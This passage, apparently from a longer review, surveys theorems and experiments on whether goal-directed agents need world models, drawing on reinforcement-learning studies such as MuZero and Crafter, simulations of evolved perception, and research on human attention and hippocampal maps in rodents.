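In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) still requires the agent to do well on every test goal, but allows it to randomise. His result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every first turn would win at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error still shrinks to zero as the number of attempts grows, but the guarantee is weaker. With 24 attempts, *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.04, his formula allows an error of about 0.19, compared with 0.10 for an agent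 that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. His goals join only two lists, while those of Richens and colleagues join a huge number, one for every order in which the arrivals at the lake could occur. The newcomer might have to bet either on reaching the lake on her next walk along the upper path or on missing it on both of her next two. If she prefers the first bet, she is treating the chance of reaching it as more than about 0.38. If she would rather bet on missing it once than on reaching it once, she is treating that chance as less than 0.5. A series of such choices narrows the range further, and the error falls faster than in the original theorem, roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

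Cifuentes extends his result for randomising agents to environments that the agent cannot fully see. He calls the outcome somewhat counterintuitive, since the theorem holds even if every place in town looks the same. He explains that the goals are about where the agent really is, whatever it can see, so it may achieve one without noticing. The agent needs its knowledge only for the bet it makes on the first turn. After that, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. This depends on the goals having no time limit, and Cifuentes thinks the result might be false if slowness counted against the agent. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it would not have to know the underlying world at all.

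The goals in this proof therefore amount to questions about hidden facts. Real goals often concern things the agent can at least partly observe, and they usually reward speed, so the result may not apply to them.

### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi's theorems on memory apply directly to the farmer and the trader, who had to decide what to store. An agent whose memory is the same after two different histories will behave the same way after both. If those histories call for opposite bets, and the right bet has a large advantage in each case, the agent must do badly after at least one of them. An agent with a low enough shortfall must therefore have different memories after such histories.

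Nayebi then considers two agents that face the same tests, each with a shortfall close to zero. He proves that if both have minimal memories, which distinguish only histories that call for different confident bets, those memories must match up to a relabelling. One agent might store "1" where the other stores "wet", but both group histories in the same way.

The theorem applies only to agents that face the same tests, which is what matters for the bounded-agent objection. If the farmer and the trader both had to answer questions about rain and about the price, both would need to tell all four combinations apart, and their memories would match. But their tests differ, so with minimal memories the farmer keeps track of only rain and the trader only the price. Agents with minimal memories know the same things when their goals require the same distinctions, and otherwise differ exactly where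 their goals do. The theorem also assumes that memories are minimal. An agent with spare room might keep much more than it needs, and then the theorem gives no reason to expect its memory to match any other agent's.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that pursues several goals in several versions of an environment without being told which version it is in. They prove that if two versions require different actions in the same place, and good agents are likely to pass through that place, then any agent that does nearly as well as possible must have different memories there in the two versions. An agent could still do well in many versions without knowing which one it is in, as long as the same actions are good in all of them.

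Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid with a corridor leading to a fork. The agent knows whether it should go to the upper or the lower end. In half of the cases the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent has to try one to find out. The researchers trained several kinds of neural network, eight times each. They then checked whether a simple classifier could detect swapped controls from a network's internal state on a return visit to the fork. They also trained a second network to predict from that state where each action at the fork would lead.

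| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy on return visits | Error in predicting the next place | Error from always guessing the commonest place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Remembers the last three steps | 0.88 | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent memory of places | 0.75 | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent memory of places and actions | 0.78 | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but told about the controls | 1.00 | Not reported | 0% | 50% |

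On the first visit to the fork, the four agents that were not told about the controls could not have known about them, and the classifier did no better than chance on their internal states. The later results fit the theorem. The agent with no memory did worse than the 50% it could have scored by always choosing one direction, because it often hesitated at the fork or turned back.

The prediction errors support a second theorem, which holds that memory can contain a local model of what each action does. But the theorem assumes that the agent's memory is good enough to estimate the value of special probe goals. Each of those values is itself a prediction about the next place, so the theorem assumes much of what it concludes. The experiment gives some independent support, since the agents trained only on going up and going down. However, they had just one hidden fact to discover, and both goals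 required it.

### How much a single goal reveals

All of these results concern agents with many goals. Harwood and colleagues worked out how much an agent must know to pursue just one. In their setting a goal is a reward function over states, and the agent follows a deterministic policy that earns the most reward possible. They begin with complete ignorance about the environment, which they represent by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. They then calculate how much one learns about the environment by finding out which policy is best, measured as the mutual information between the two. With *S* states and *A* actions, the answer is exactly

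*S* log₂ *A* bits.

The proof uses the symmetry between actions. There are *A*^*S* policies, because the agent can choose any of *A* actions in each of *S* states. If the best policy in some town uses the upper path at the reed beds, swapping the effects of the upper and lower paths there gives an equally likely town whose best policy uses the lower path. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of possible towns, and learning which one is best cuts the possibilities down by a factor of *A*^*S*. The result also holds for other starting beliefs, if they are symmetric across actions.

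The amount of information the best policy carries does not depend on which reward the agent pursues, as long as the reward function isn't constant. The same formula applies whether the agent discounts later rewards, adds them up over a fixed period or averages them over time. In a town with three places and two paths from each, the best policy for finding birds and the best policy for covering miles both carry three bits.

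The subject of those bits does depend on the reward. Suppose the birdwatcher cares only about being at the reed beds next, and the cyclist only about being at the lake next. From the reed beds, the upper path is more likely than the lower one to lead back to the reed beds, and also more likely to lead to the lake, so both take it. An observer learns the first fact from the birdwatcher's choice and the second from the cyclist's. Each choice carries one bit, and neither fact implies the other. The same action can thus carry different information about the town, depending on the goal behind it.

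In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy for one reward carries about 46 bits of information, while a full model has 1,900 probabilities that can vary independently. The best policies for ten rewards together carry at most about 460 bits, and fewer if they overlap. An agent has to be good at a great many goals before its choices contain enough information to specify nearly the whole environment.

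The formula gives the information that the best policy must carry, but an agent that learned the policy from experience would normally know more. To discover that the upper path is better, the birdwatcher would have to walk both paths often enough to compare them, which would give her rough estimates of where each one leads. Some of those estimates would be useful to the cyclist. How much extra knowledge an agent gains depends on how it learns, which the formula leaves out.

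## Experiments with trained and simulated agents

The cleanest way to test the bounded-agent objection would be to train two agents in the same environment, changing only the reward, and then test them with the same questions about the environment. Their answers could differ because the rewards led them to explore different places, or because they retained different information from the same data. To separate these explanations, the experimenter would also have to give both agents the same data.

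Researchers can also mistake the effects of capacity and architecture for effects of an agent's goal. A network too small to store the whole environment has to leave something out whatever its goal, and networks with different designs may keep different information for reasons unrelated to reward. Few experiments control for all of these factors.

### What MuZero's model gets right

MuZero, DeepMind's system for board games and Atari games, uses a model that it learns only in order to score well. It has three parts:

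1. One network turns the current observation, such as a game screen, into a list of numbers called a latent state.
2. Another takes a latent state and an action and produces the next latent state and a predicted reward.
3. A third takes a latent state and produces a policy and a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come.

To choose an action, MuZero searches through sequences of actions inside this model. The policy steers the search towards promising sequences, and the value scores the positions where they end. To learn, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs the model through the same actions and adjusts its predictions. The predicted rewards should match the real ones, the predicted values should match the rewards that followed plus an estimate of the rest, and the predicted policy should match how often the search tried each action. The training doesn't require MuZero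 to predict the next observation.

Grimm and colleagues had argued that this training makes the model roughly value equivalent for the policy MuZero is following. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the models predict reward in practice. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

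When an agent followed its own policy, its model predicted rewards a few steps ahead almost perfectly. The errors grew steadily as the model predicted further ahead, up to the limits used in training, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models did not fully reach the standard they were trained to meet, even for the policy that had produced their data.

The researchers then tried all 256 sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, which has two possible actions, and every sequence of four actions in the other two games. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' policies became less random.

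They also used an agent's model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agents adopted later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were larger and the effect was stronger.

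An agent can improve only so much by thinking ahead if its model can't predict the results of actions its policy rarely takes. Jinke He and colleagues let trained agents search without guidance from their policies, and replaced the learned values with random play inside the model, so that only the model's predictions mattered. The unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search using the game's true rules. Guidance from the policy helped partly because it kept the search among actions that the model could predict.

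A birdwatcher with a model like this could predict what she would see on a morning at the reed beds but not how many species she would see up the hill road. She cares only about birds, so her model has gaps even on matters that bear on her goal.

All the agents in a game had the same reward, so the study doesn't compare goals. It also leaves open whether the errors come from the data or from what the models had to predict. A model that learned to predict observations from the same play might also fail on unfamiliar actions. He and colleagues suspect that the richer training signal from predicting observations would help when data are scarce, but they did not test this. Capacity could matter too, since the Cart Pole networks had latent states of only eight numbers.

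### Agents that learn to predict what they see

Other agents do learn to predict observations. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict the next screen of an Atari game. Zhang recorded the networks' internal activity on 10,000 screens per game and used simple regressions, called probes, to recover facts such as the position of the ball. A probe's accuracy, *R*², is 1 if it recovers the fact exactly, 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average, and negative if it does worse. For Breakout, the best linear probes scored:

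| Source of the information | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw screen | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and score columns give little evidence of what the networks learned, since the same kind of probe can read both facts from the raw screen. But the networks had to compute the ball's position in a form that a linear probe could use. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes recovered this position with an *R*² of 0.97 or more in both systems.

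Zhang also shifted IRIS's internal state in the direction that the probe associated with the ball. Larger shifts changed IRIS's predictions more, which Zhang takes as evidence that IRIS uses the information. But larger shifts in any direction might change the predictions more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

The ball's position is the most important thing for a Breakout player to know, but of the four facts, it is the one the networks tracked least well. This may be because the ball covers only a few pixels, so misplacing it adds little to the error of a network that predicts screens. Networks that learn to predict observations therefore learn some facts better than others, as do networks that learn to predict rewards.

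Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, gives a clearer case. In one simulated environment, a hidden number determines how strongly each value of a signal depends on the one before. It is impossible to see in a single frame, but a simple regression on successive frames recovers it with an *R*² of 0.81. Networks trained to predict what comes next did not store it at all, as far as any probe could tell. Vakalis calculated that keeping track of it would have reduced their prediction error by only about 0.3%. When the same kind of network also had to predict the number itself, a probe recovered it with an *R*² of 0.78. (In a second run, the network memorised its training examples instead, until Vakalis gave the extra task ten times as much weight.)

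Zhang's study cannot isolate the effect of reward, because it has no comparison with an agent trained on reward alone. IRIS and DIAMOND also collect their training screens by playing for reward, so their goals may have affected which situations they learned to predict.

### What a value function picks up

An agent can also learn to act without an explicit model of its environment. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, which it can do without having to predict what will happen next.

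The researchers trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a point the first time it manages each of 22 achievements, such as mining a diamond, and gains or loses a tenth of a point when its health rises or falls. After 10 billion training steps, the researchers froze the network and edited situations from the game to see how the critic's estimates changed. They made four versions of each situation, with or without a diamond and with or without the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. A critic that had learned this rule should value the version with both above the other three. A random ranking would pass this test a quarter of the time.

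| Rule | Situations tested | Critic's estimates fit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 96% |
| Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 88% |
| A plant is edible only when ripe | 1,883 | 99% |
| Water is most valuable to a thirsty agent in poor health | 9,473 | 82% |
| Food is most valuable to a hungry agent in poor health | 9,692 | 83% |

So an agent can learn a good deal about how its environment works just by learning to predict reward. But every rule in the table affects reward, so this result is to be expected if the bounded-agent objection is right. The researchers did not test for off-goal knowledge, meaning knowledge that makes no difference to the agent's score.

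The agent has no memory of what it has already achieved, and its critic takes a shortcut, using the inventory to judge how much of the game is left. Replacing an early-game inventory with a late-game one lowered the critic's estimate in both early and late situations for 89% of the 10,000 pairs tested. In ordinary play the inventory is a good guide, because an agent with few tools still has most of its points left to earn. But taking away a pickaxe would not let the agent earn the point for making it again. The shortcut, like MuZero's predictions, works in the situations the agent normally reaches and fails in others.

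In 69% of test games, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, usually when it was about to lose health and the critic expected negative reward. The researchers also trained another agent from the same random seed with a two-point penalty for dying. It stopped walking into lava and became much better at the two hardest achievements. They compared how the two agents behaved, not what their critics had learned. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the results.

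### Changing only the goal

An older simulation comes closer to the ideal test. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, simulated a simple bacterium that looks for food. At each step it senses only whether it is facing towards or away from the source of a chemical, and it can run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. Its world model consists of four probabilities, which give the chance that it will face the source after running or tumbling, depending on whether it was facing towards or away from the source before.

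The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions while learning. Some agents pursued their goal of facing the source, some sought information, some did both, and some acted at random. For each method, the researchers averaged the results of 300 learned models. They also gave agents the opposite goal, facing away from the source, without changing anything else.

The agents that sought information or acted at random learned the most accurate models, and changing the goal did not affect what they learned. The agents that only pursued their goal learned the least accurate models. They mostly ran while facing the source, so they learned what running does in that direction and much less about the other three cases. When the researchers reversed the goal, these agents mostly ran while facing away and learned about that instead. The same was true of the agents that combined the goal with seeking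 information.

The agents' goals caused these differences by affecting the data they learned from. Limited capacity cannot explain the differences because the agents had only four probabilities to remember, and architecture cannot explain them because it was the same for all the agents. Theory predicts this effect even for agents with unlimited computation, which may never learn about actions they don't take.

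Having a goal helped the agents only when they also explored. In a later test, every agent used the same rule for choosing actions, so that only their models differed. The agents that had combined the goal with seeking information reached the source most reliably and after the least training, although their models were less accurate than those of the agents that had acted at random. The models of the agents that had only pursued the goal hardly improved with more training, because poor early models led to poor actions, which produced data that did not correct the models.

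The simulation doesn't show whether the agents held false beliefs or merely had gaps in their knowledge, because the accuracy score compares each agent's average estimate with the truth and doesn't measure the agent's confidence. An agent that had hardly ever tumbled might have known that its estimate for tumbling was a guess.

Vakalis's main experiments test the other route, in which agents see the same data but retain different information. A network learned to reconstruct images that changed over time. Each image depended on four hidden variables and a much more prominent distraction. The variables changed on their own, so nothing the network learned could affect what it saw. Vakalis gave the network an additional target, such as a reward to predict, and then measured how well a probe could recover the variables from part of the network's state.

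When the reward was a single weighted sum of the four variables, the probe recovered the four with an *R*² of only 0.10. It recovered the sum itself with an *R*² of 0.49. When the reward depended on the distraction instead, the probe recovered the distraction with an *R*² of 0.87. Vakalis then increased the number of independent sums that the network had to predict:

| Independent sums to predict | Variables the network stored | *R*² for all four variables |
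|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.545 |

With data and architecture fixed, the network stored more information about the world as the number of rewards grew. Giving more weight to a single sum did not make it store more variables, and shuffling the targets so that they no longer matched the images removed the effect. These results match the theory that each additional use for a model, here each additional reward, rules out some false versions of it.

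But the effect disappeared when every frame showed all four variables clearly. The network then stored all four whether it had to predict one reward, many or none. The reward affected only what the network would otherwise have left out. The result also depended on which part of the state the network could use to predict the target. In the main experiment, it could use only the part that Vakalis measured. When it could use the rest as well, it relied on information there, and the variables did not appear in the measured part.

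Two agents with the same goal, data and design can also differ by chance in what they store. In another of Vakalis's experiments, a network could learn a variable by an easy route or a harder one. In nine of twenty training runs that differed only in their random starting points, it used the harder route.

### Same goal, different method

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares agents that had the same goal but learned to reach it in different ways. The researchers trained two networks, identical except for their output layers, to find the goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices. One learned with DQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the best, and the other with PPO. Both solved the maze.

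The DQN network represented places in the maze similarly if they were equivalent with respect to the goal, such as corridors that mirrored each other. The PPO network instead represented places similarly if they had the same best next move. These groupings rarely match, since only 5% of the pairs of places that share a best move are also equivalent.

DQN and PPO also collect data differently, which could have caused the difference in their representations. To check this, the researchers trained a third kind of network in a smaller maze. It estimated values as DQN does but collected data as PPO does, and its representations resembled DQN's. So the difference came mainly from what the networks learned to estimate.

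The learning algorithm also affected how well the networks adapted to a new goal. Halvagal and colleagues trained networks on one of three Atari games, Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, and then switched them to another. Previous training mostly helped the DQN networks, while the PPO networks mostly gained nothing or did worse than networks trained from scratch. The DQN networks also did badly in one case, when switched from Space Invaders, which is symmetrical from left to right, to Pong, which is symmetrical from top to bottom. The researchers describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation, and each result is an average over only three runs.

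For the bounded-agent objection, this means that part of the difference between two agents with different goals could come from the training method.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a network on many goals in the same 25-square grid. In each task, the reward was in a different place and the squares looked different. The network read a record of another agent wandering around the grid and learned to predict the best move from any square. In over 60% of tests on new tasks, it took a shorter route to the reward than the one in the record, even through squares that the record did not include. Random choices did this in 2% of tests.

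The result suggests that the network learned the layout of the grid. That would fit the theorems about agents with many goals, since an agent that has to reach any square from any other needs to know how the squares connect. But the researchers did not train a network on only one reward location for comparison, so they could not tell how much having many goals contributed to this learning. They also told the network which move was best during training, which is more information than a reward provides.

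### When researchers have to build the filter

Pursuing a goal is not enough to make an agent ignore irrelevant detail, so researchers have to teach agents to ignore it. DreamerV3, a leading agent among those that learn a world model by reconstructing images, learns to control simulated robots from video. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) tested it on six such tasks, with a plain background and then with one that changed at random at every step. The background had no effect on reward, but the agent's average score fell by about half when the background changed.

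| | Plain background | Changing background |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 777 | 397 |
| TaskSense | 708 | 490 |

TaskSense adds a filter to DreamerV3 that divides each image into 64 patches and chooses which ones to attend to, with a penalty for attending to many. The agent reconstructs only the chosen patches. Because the filter could avoid the penalty by attending to nothing, TaskSense also trains the agent to infer its own last action from how the image has changed. The filter learned where to look from this task. Without it, attention spread over the image and scores fell substantially. Islam and Huber argue that predicting reward alone is too weak a signal for learning good visual representations.

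So the useful filter came from what the agent could control, not from its goal. Islam and Huber acknowledge that these can differ, because a feature that reveals the agent's last action may not matter for long-term reward. They describe TaskSense as matching DreamerV3 on plain backgrounds, but its average score was 9% lower, and on the two-legged running task it scored 474 to DreamerV3's 724. The filter may have removed useful information. Islam and Huber did not measure how much either agent knew about the background, so the scores are only indirect evidence about knowledge.

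In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) started from a network with 350 million parameters that had already learned to predict video from 200 tasks. They divided its representation of each image into four groups, according to whether the content responded to the agent's actions and whether it mattered for reward. On a scale where 0 is random action and 1 is an expert, this change raised the average score from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions of familiar tasks. Neither the original nor the reorganised version did meaningfully better than random in four new environments.

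When only the background of a scene changed, most of the resulting change occurred outside the groups that mattered for reward. The network still encoded the background, because the four groups together had to reconstruct the whole image. It was large enough to keep irrelevant detail separate instead of discarding it. This is close to the standard picture of an agent, in which the goal determines how the agent uses its world model but not what the model contains. The result depends heavily on the network's capacity and on its original training, which was unrelated to any single task's reward.

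### Simulated evolution

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues have asked whether evolution favours accurate perception. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, and an animal's senses have limited capacity, so evolution might produce senses that track what benefits the animal instead of what is there. *Objects of consciousness* (2014), by Hoffman and Chetan Prakash, studies this question using evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population, and genetic algorithms, which copy programs according to how well they perform and randomly alter the copies. In the group's simulations, perception tuned to payoff can drive accurate perception to extinction.

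Hoffman and Prakash also doubt that physical objects exist when nobody perceives them. This looks self-defeating, since their argument relies on the theory of evolution, which is about physical objects such as animals and DNA. They answer that they need only the theory's abstract core, a process of variation, selection and retention that could apply to anything.

A small example shows how payoff can favour inaccurate perception. Suppose a creature chooses between two pools whose salt levels are whole numbers from 0 to 10, all equally likely. It gets 5 points at level 5 and one point fewer for each level above or below that. It can see each pool in one of only two colours. An accurate creature might see levels 0 to 5 as dark and 6 to 10 as light. A creature tuned to payoff might see the good levels, 3 to 7, as green and the rest as red. Sometimes, though, the creature needs to collect salt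 and gets one point for each level of salt instead.

| What the creature sees | Average points when it drinks | Average points when it collects salt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.27 | 5.00 |
| Dark or light | 2.40 | 6.36 |
| Green or red | 2.97 | 5.00 |
| The exact level | 3.18 | 6.82 |

If the creature only drinks, seeing green and red is better than seeing dark and light. Seeing the exact level is better still, but if that used more than about 0.21 points' worth of energy per choice, selection would favour green and red. The creature that sees green and red can't tell level 2 from level 8, but it isn't mistaken about them unless it takes the colours to be a scale of saltiness. So the example supports the mild form of the bounded-agent objection, in which an agent's goals leave gaps in its knowledge.

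If the creature collects salt instead, seeing green and red is no better than seeing nothing, because green pools and red pools are equally salty on average. If it has both goals, it could combine the two colourings and see four colours, for saltiness 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 7, and 8 to 10. For each goal, the four colours do at least as well as the better pair, and they form a rough but accurate scale of saltiness. More goals would generally make the scale finer.

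Marlene Berke and colleagues replied to Hoffman in 2022 that perception has to serve many goals and does not change whenever the goal changes. A stick looks much the same whether someone wants it for firewood or as a weapon. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perception tuned to payoff and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew. This parallels Vakalis's result that a network stored more of the hidden variables when it had to predict more rewards.

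*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2022) also found an advantage for accuracy. Its simulated agents had to communicate about objects, and perceiving the relevant features accurately helped them do so. But this was their only task, and the advantage was limited to accuracy about those features.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), a later paper from Hoffman's group, questions the standard used to judge whether perception is accurate. It argues that people interpret even a light meter's readings through their own perceptions and concepts, so a match between measured and perceived brightness would show only that two kinds of observation agree. Whether or not this doubt applies to human beings, it doesn't affect the simulations, because the programmer sets the salt levels and knows what they are.

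The results of all these evolutionary simulations depend on limits the modeller chooses. With enough colours and no penalty for using them, the creature could see every level exactly and do as well as possible at both tasks. Berke's reply also depends on perception being inflexible. A creature that could switch between two pairs of colours, green and red for drinking and dark and light for collecting salt, would score 2.97 and 6.36 on those tasks with only two colours at a time, and would never need an accurate scale.

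## Experiments with people and animals

Unlike simulated creatures, people and animals have limits that no modeller chose. An experimenter can change their goals and then test what they noticed, remembered or believed. But the experimenter has less control than a modeller, because nobody can copy a rat and give the copy a different goal, and a rat that gets no food may still have some other goal.

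### Seeing what the task calls for

People often fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to count a basketball team's passes. Most counted correctly, but many did not notice a person dressed as a gorilla walking through the scene.

In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The scans had an average of ten nodules each, and the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into the last one. Only four radiologists noticed it, and none of the untrained volunteers in the study did. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

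All the radiologists had the same task, so this experiment alone doesn't show that a different goal would have changed what they saw. They may also have missed the gorilla partly because they had no reason to expect one in a lung, just as the farmer who assumes every day will be dry ignores the noticeboard partly because of that assumption.

A follow-up by Drew's group, which Radiology Today covered, deals with both problems. This time the last scan contained a large breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes, which any radiologist would want to find. Fifty radiologists searched the scans for lung nodules, while another 30 searched the same scans for a broader range of abnormalities.

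| What the radiologists searched for | Missed the breast mass | Missed the lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 66% | 30% |
| A broader range of abnormalities | 3% | 10% |

Both groups had the same profession and read the same scans, but they received different instructions. The researchers tested the second group separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain a fall from 66% to 3%.

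The instructions changed the radiologists' immediate task, not their final goals. Presumably both groups wanted patients to live, and missing a breast cancer works against that goal. So the radiologists paid attention to what served their subgoal, even where this harmed the goal behind it. The bounded-agent objection assumes that an agent good at achieving its goal spends the effort to learn the facts that help. These radiologists were good at their jobs, but two-thirds of them overlooked one of the most useful facts in the scan.

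Missing the mass can also leave a radiologist with a false belief as well as a gap in knowledge. After searching a scan and noticing nothing else wrong, the radiologist may well conclude that nothing else is wrong. The birdwatcher, by contrast, knows that she has never measured the gradient of Station Road.

It's unclear whether skill weakens the effect. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) cites evidence that skilled basketball players notice the gorilla on the court more often than novices do. But in the study's own experiment, professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint. The researchers suggest that the analysts were better at filtering out details irrelevant to the comparison. If so, skill can free attention for other things in one task but narrow it in another.

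Most of this evidence comes from small studies. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found only five papers that specifically tested radiologists. It also reports an older finding that noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others, much as Simon's satisficer would stop searching early.

### Planning with part of the map

Even when people can see everything, they may not use all of it to plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked how someone with limited capacity should choose what to leave out. They call the simplified version of a problem a construal. In their experiments the problem was a maze, and a construal was the set of obstacles a person took into account. The value of a construal *c* is

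VOR(*c*) = *U*(*π*_c) − *C*(*c*)

where *π*_c is the best plan for a maze containing only those obstacles, *U* is how well that plan does in the real maze, and *C* is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step through the maze costs one point. An obstacle is therefore worth including if planning without it would cost more than one extra step.

An obstacle can matter even if it is far from the best route. Suppose a lane looks like a short cut to the estuary but has a locked gate at the far end. A birdwatcher needs to know about the gate even if she never goes near it, because otherwise she would take the lane instead of the main road. Ho and colleagues designed some of their mazes around obstacles like this gate, because the theory predicts that people will remember them, while simpler theories based on distance do not.

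In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After every maze, the researchers asked them how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that they should include according to the theory. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction. The result held for another 162 people who had to plan in advance because the obstacles disappeared once the dot moved.

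Asking people how aware they were is a weak test of memory, so in a third experiment 78 people were asked which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just finished. They were more accurate and more confident about the obstacles the theory included. In another version, people saw no obstacles until they pointed at them with the mouse, and they pointed more often and for longer at the ones that mattered for the plan.

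Two control groups helped rule out other explanations. One group of 88 people saw the same patterns for the same length of time but had to watch for a red dot. Another 80 followed a trail of crumbs along the routes that earlier participants had taken, so they made the same moves without planning. The theory still explained part of what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these two groups remembered. The researchers also compared the theory with ten rival predictors, including distance from the route and the chance that people noticed obstacles merely while imagining possible routes. On each of the nine measures, removing the theory from the statistical model worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor, or all but one.

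The red-dot group is the closest this study comes to changing only the goal. Each maze had only one destination, so nobody tested whether people with different destinations remember different obstacles in the same maze. The effect is also short-lived, and someone given a new destination can reverse it by looking again while the maze is in view. This kind of goal-dependence creates a much smaller difference between what two agents know than one of them never having visited a place.

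Ho and colleagues found the best construal by solving each maze with every possible set of obstacles, which for seven obstacles means 128 sets. This takes far more effort than planning with the full map, and the researchers say they do not mean it as a description of how people think. The same circularity problem affected the theories of limited attention. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round it. The model starts to simulate a route, looks ahead to where the simulation is going, adds any object in the way, and continues. It stores only a small share of the objects but still makes useful predictions. The goal determines the first guess at a route and the route determines where to look, so the model never needs a list of what is relevant.

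### Rewards and the brain's maps

Some researchers have looked for the effects of goals in the brain. Place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each fire at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many scientists thought that grid cells gave the brain a neutral measure of distance, like the squares on a map.

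Two experiments published together in 2019 cast doubt on this. Boccara and colleagues had rats learn three new food locations each day on a board full of holes. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* quotes their main finding, that many grid fields, the spots where a grid cell fires, "moved toward goal locations". Butler and colleagues compared rats that foraged at random with rats that had to return to a remembered reward. The entorhinal map reorganised around the remembered place, and the cells' activity then indicated the rat's position near it more precisely.

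A shift like this could mean that the rats had a wrong idea of distances near the food, or that they had a more detailed record of the place that mattered most, like a town map with an enlarged inset of the centre. Butler's result fits the second explanation better. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* reports evidence that another distortion, caused by the walls of an enclosure, affects spatial memory. But the rewarded rats could still find their food, and neither result shows that they held a false belief about where anything was.

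The hippocampus changes too. In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025), 11 mice ran along a track on which the reward moved while everything they could see stayed the same. The researchers then classified how the place cells had responded:

| What the cell did after the reward moved | Share of place cells |
|---|---|
| Kept firing at the same place on the track | 21.4% |
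| Changed its place, away from the reward | 15.6% |
| Stopped having a place | 11.2% |
| Acquired a place | 6.8% |
| Followed the reward | 4.8% |

Moving the reward affected even cells unrelated to its location. Some of the change may have happened anyway, because place cells drift from one session to the next, but the researchers found more change when the reward moved than when it stayed in place.

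In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022) found that when a reward was removed and mice stopped expecting it, the extra place cells near its location disappeared. Place cells all along the route also changed more and became less consistent from one trial to the next, although the mice still paid attention to their surroundings. Expecting a reward apparently helped them keep a reliable map of the whole route, not just of its end.

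However, *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (2025) reports no clear bias towards the goal in the firing of neurons in the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring areas. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, a 2021 review, warns that introducing a goal changes where an animal goes, how fast it moves and in which direction. Some apparent effects of the goal on the map could therefore come from the animal spending its time in different places. The goal would still cause these effects, but by changing how the animal explores, so an animal with the same goal that moved differently would not show them.

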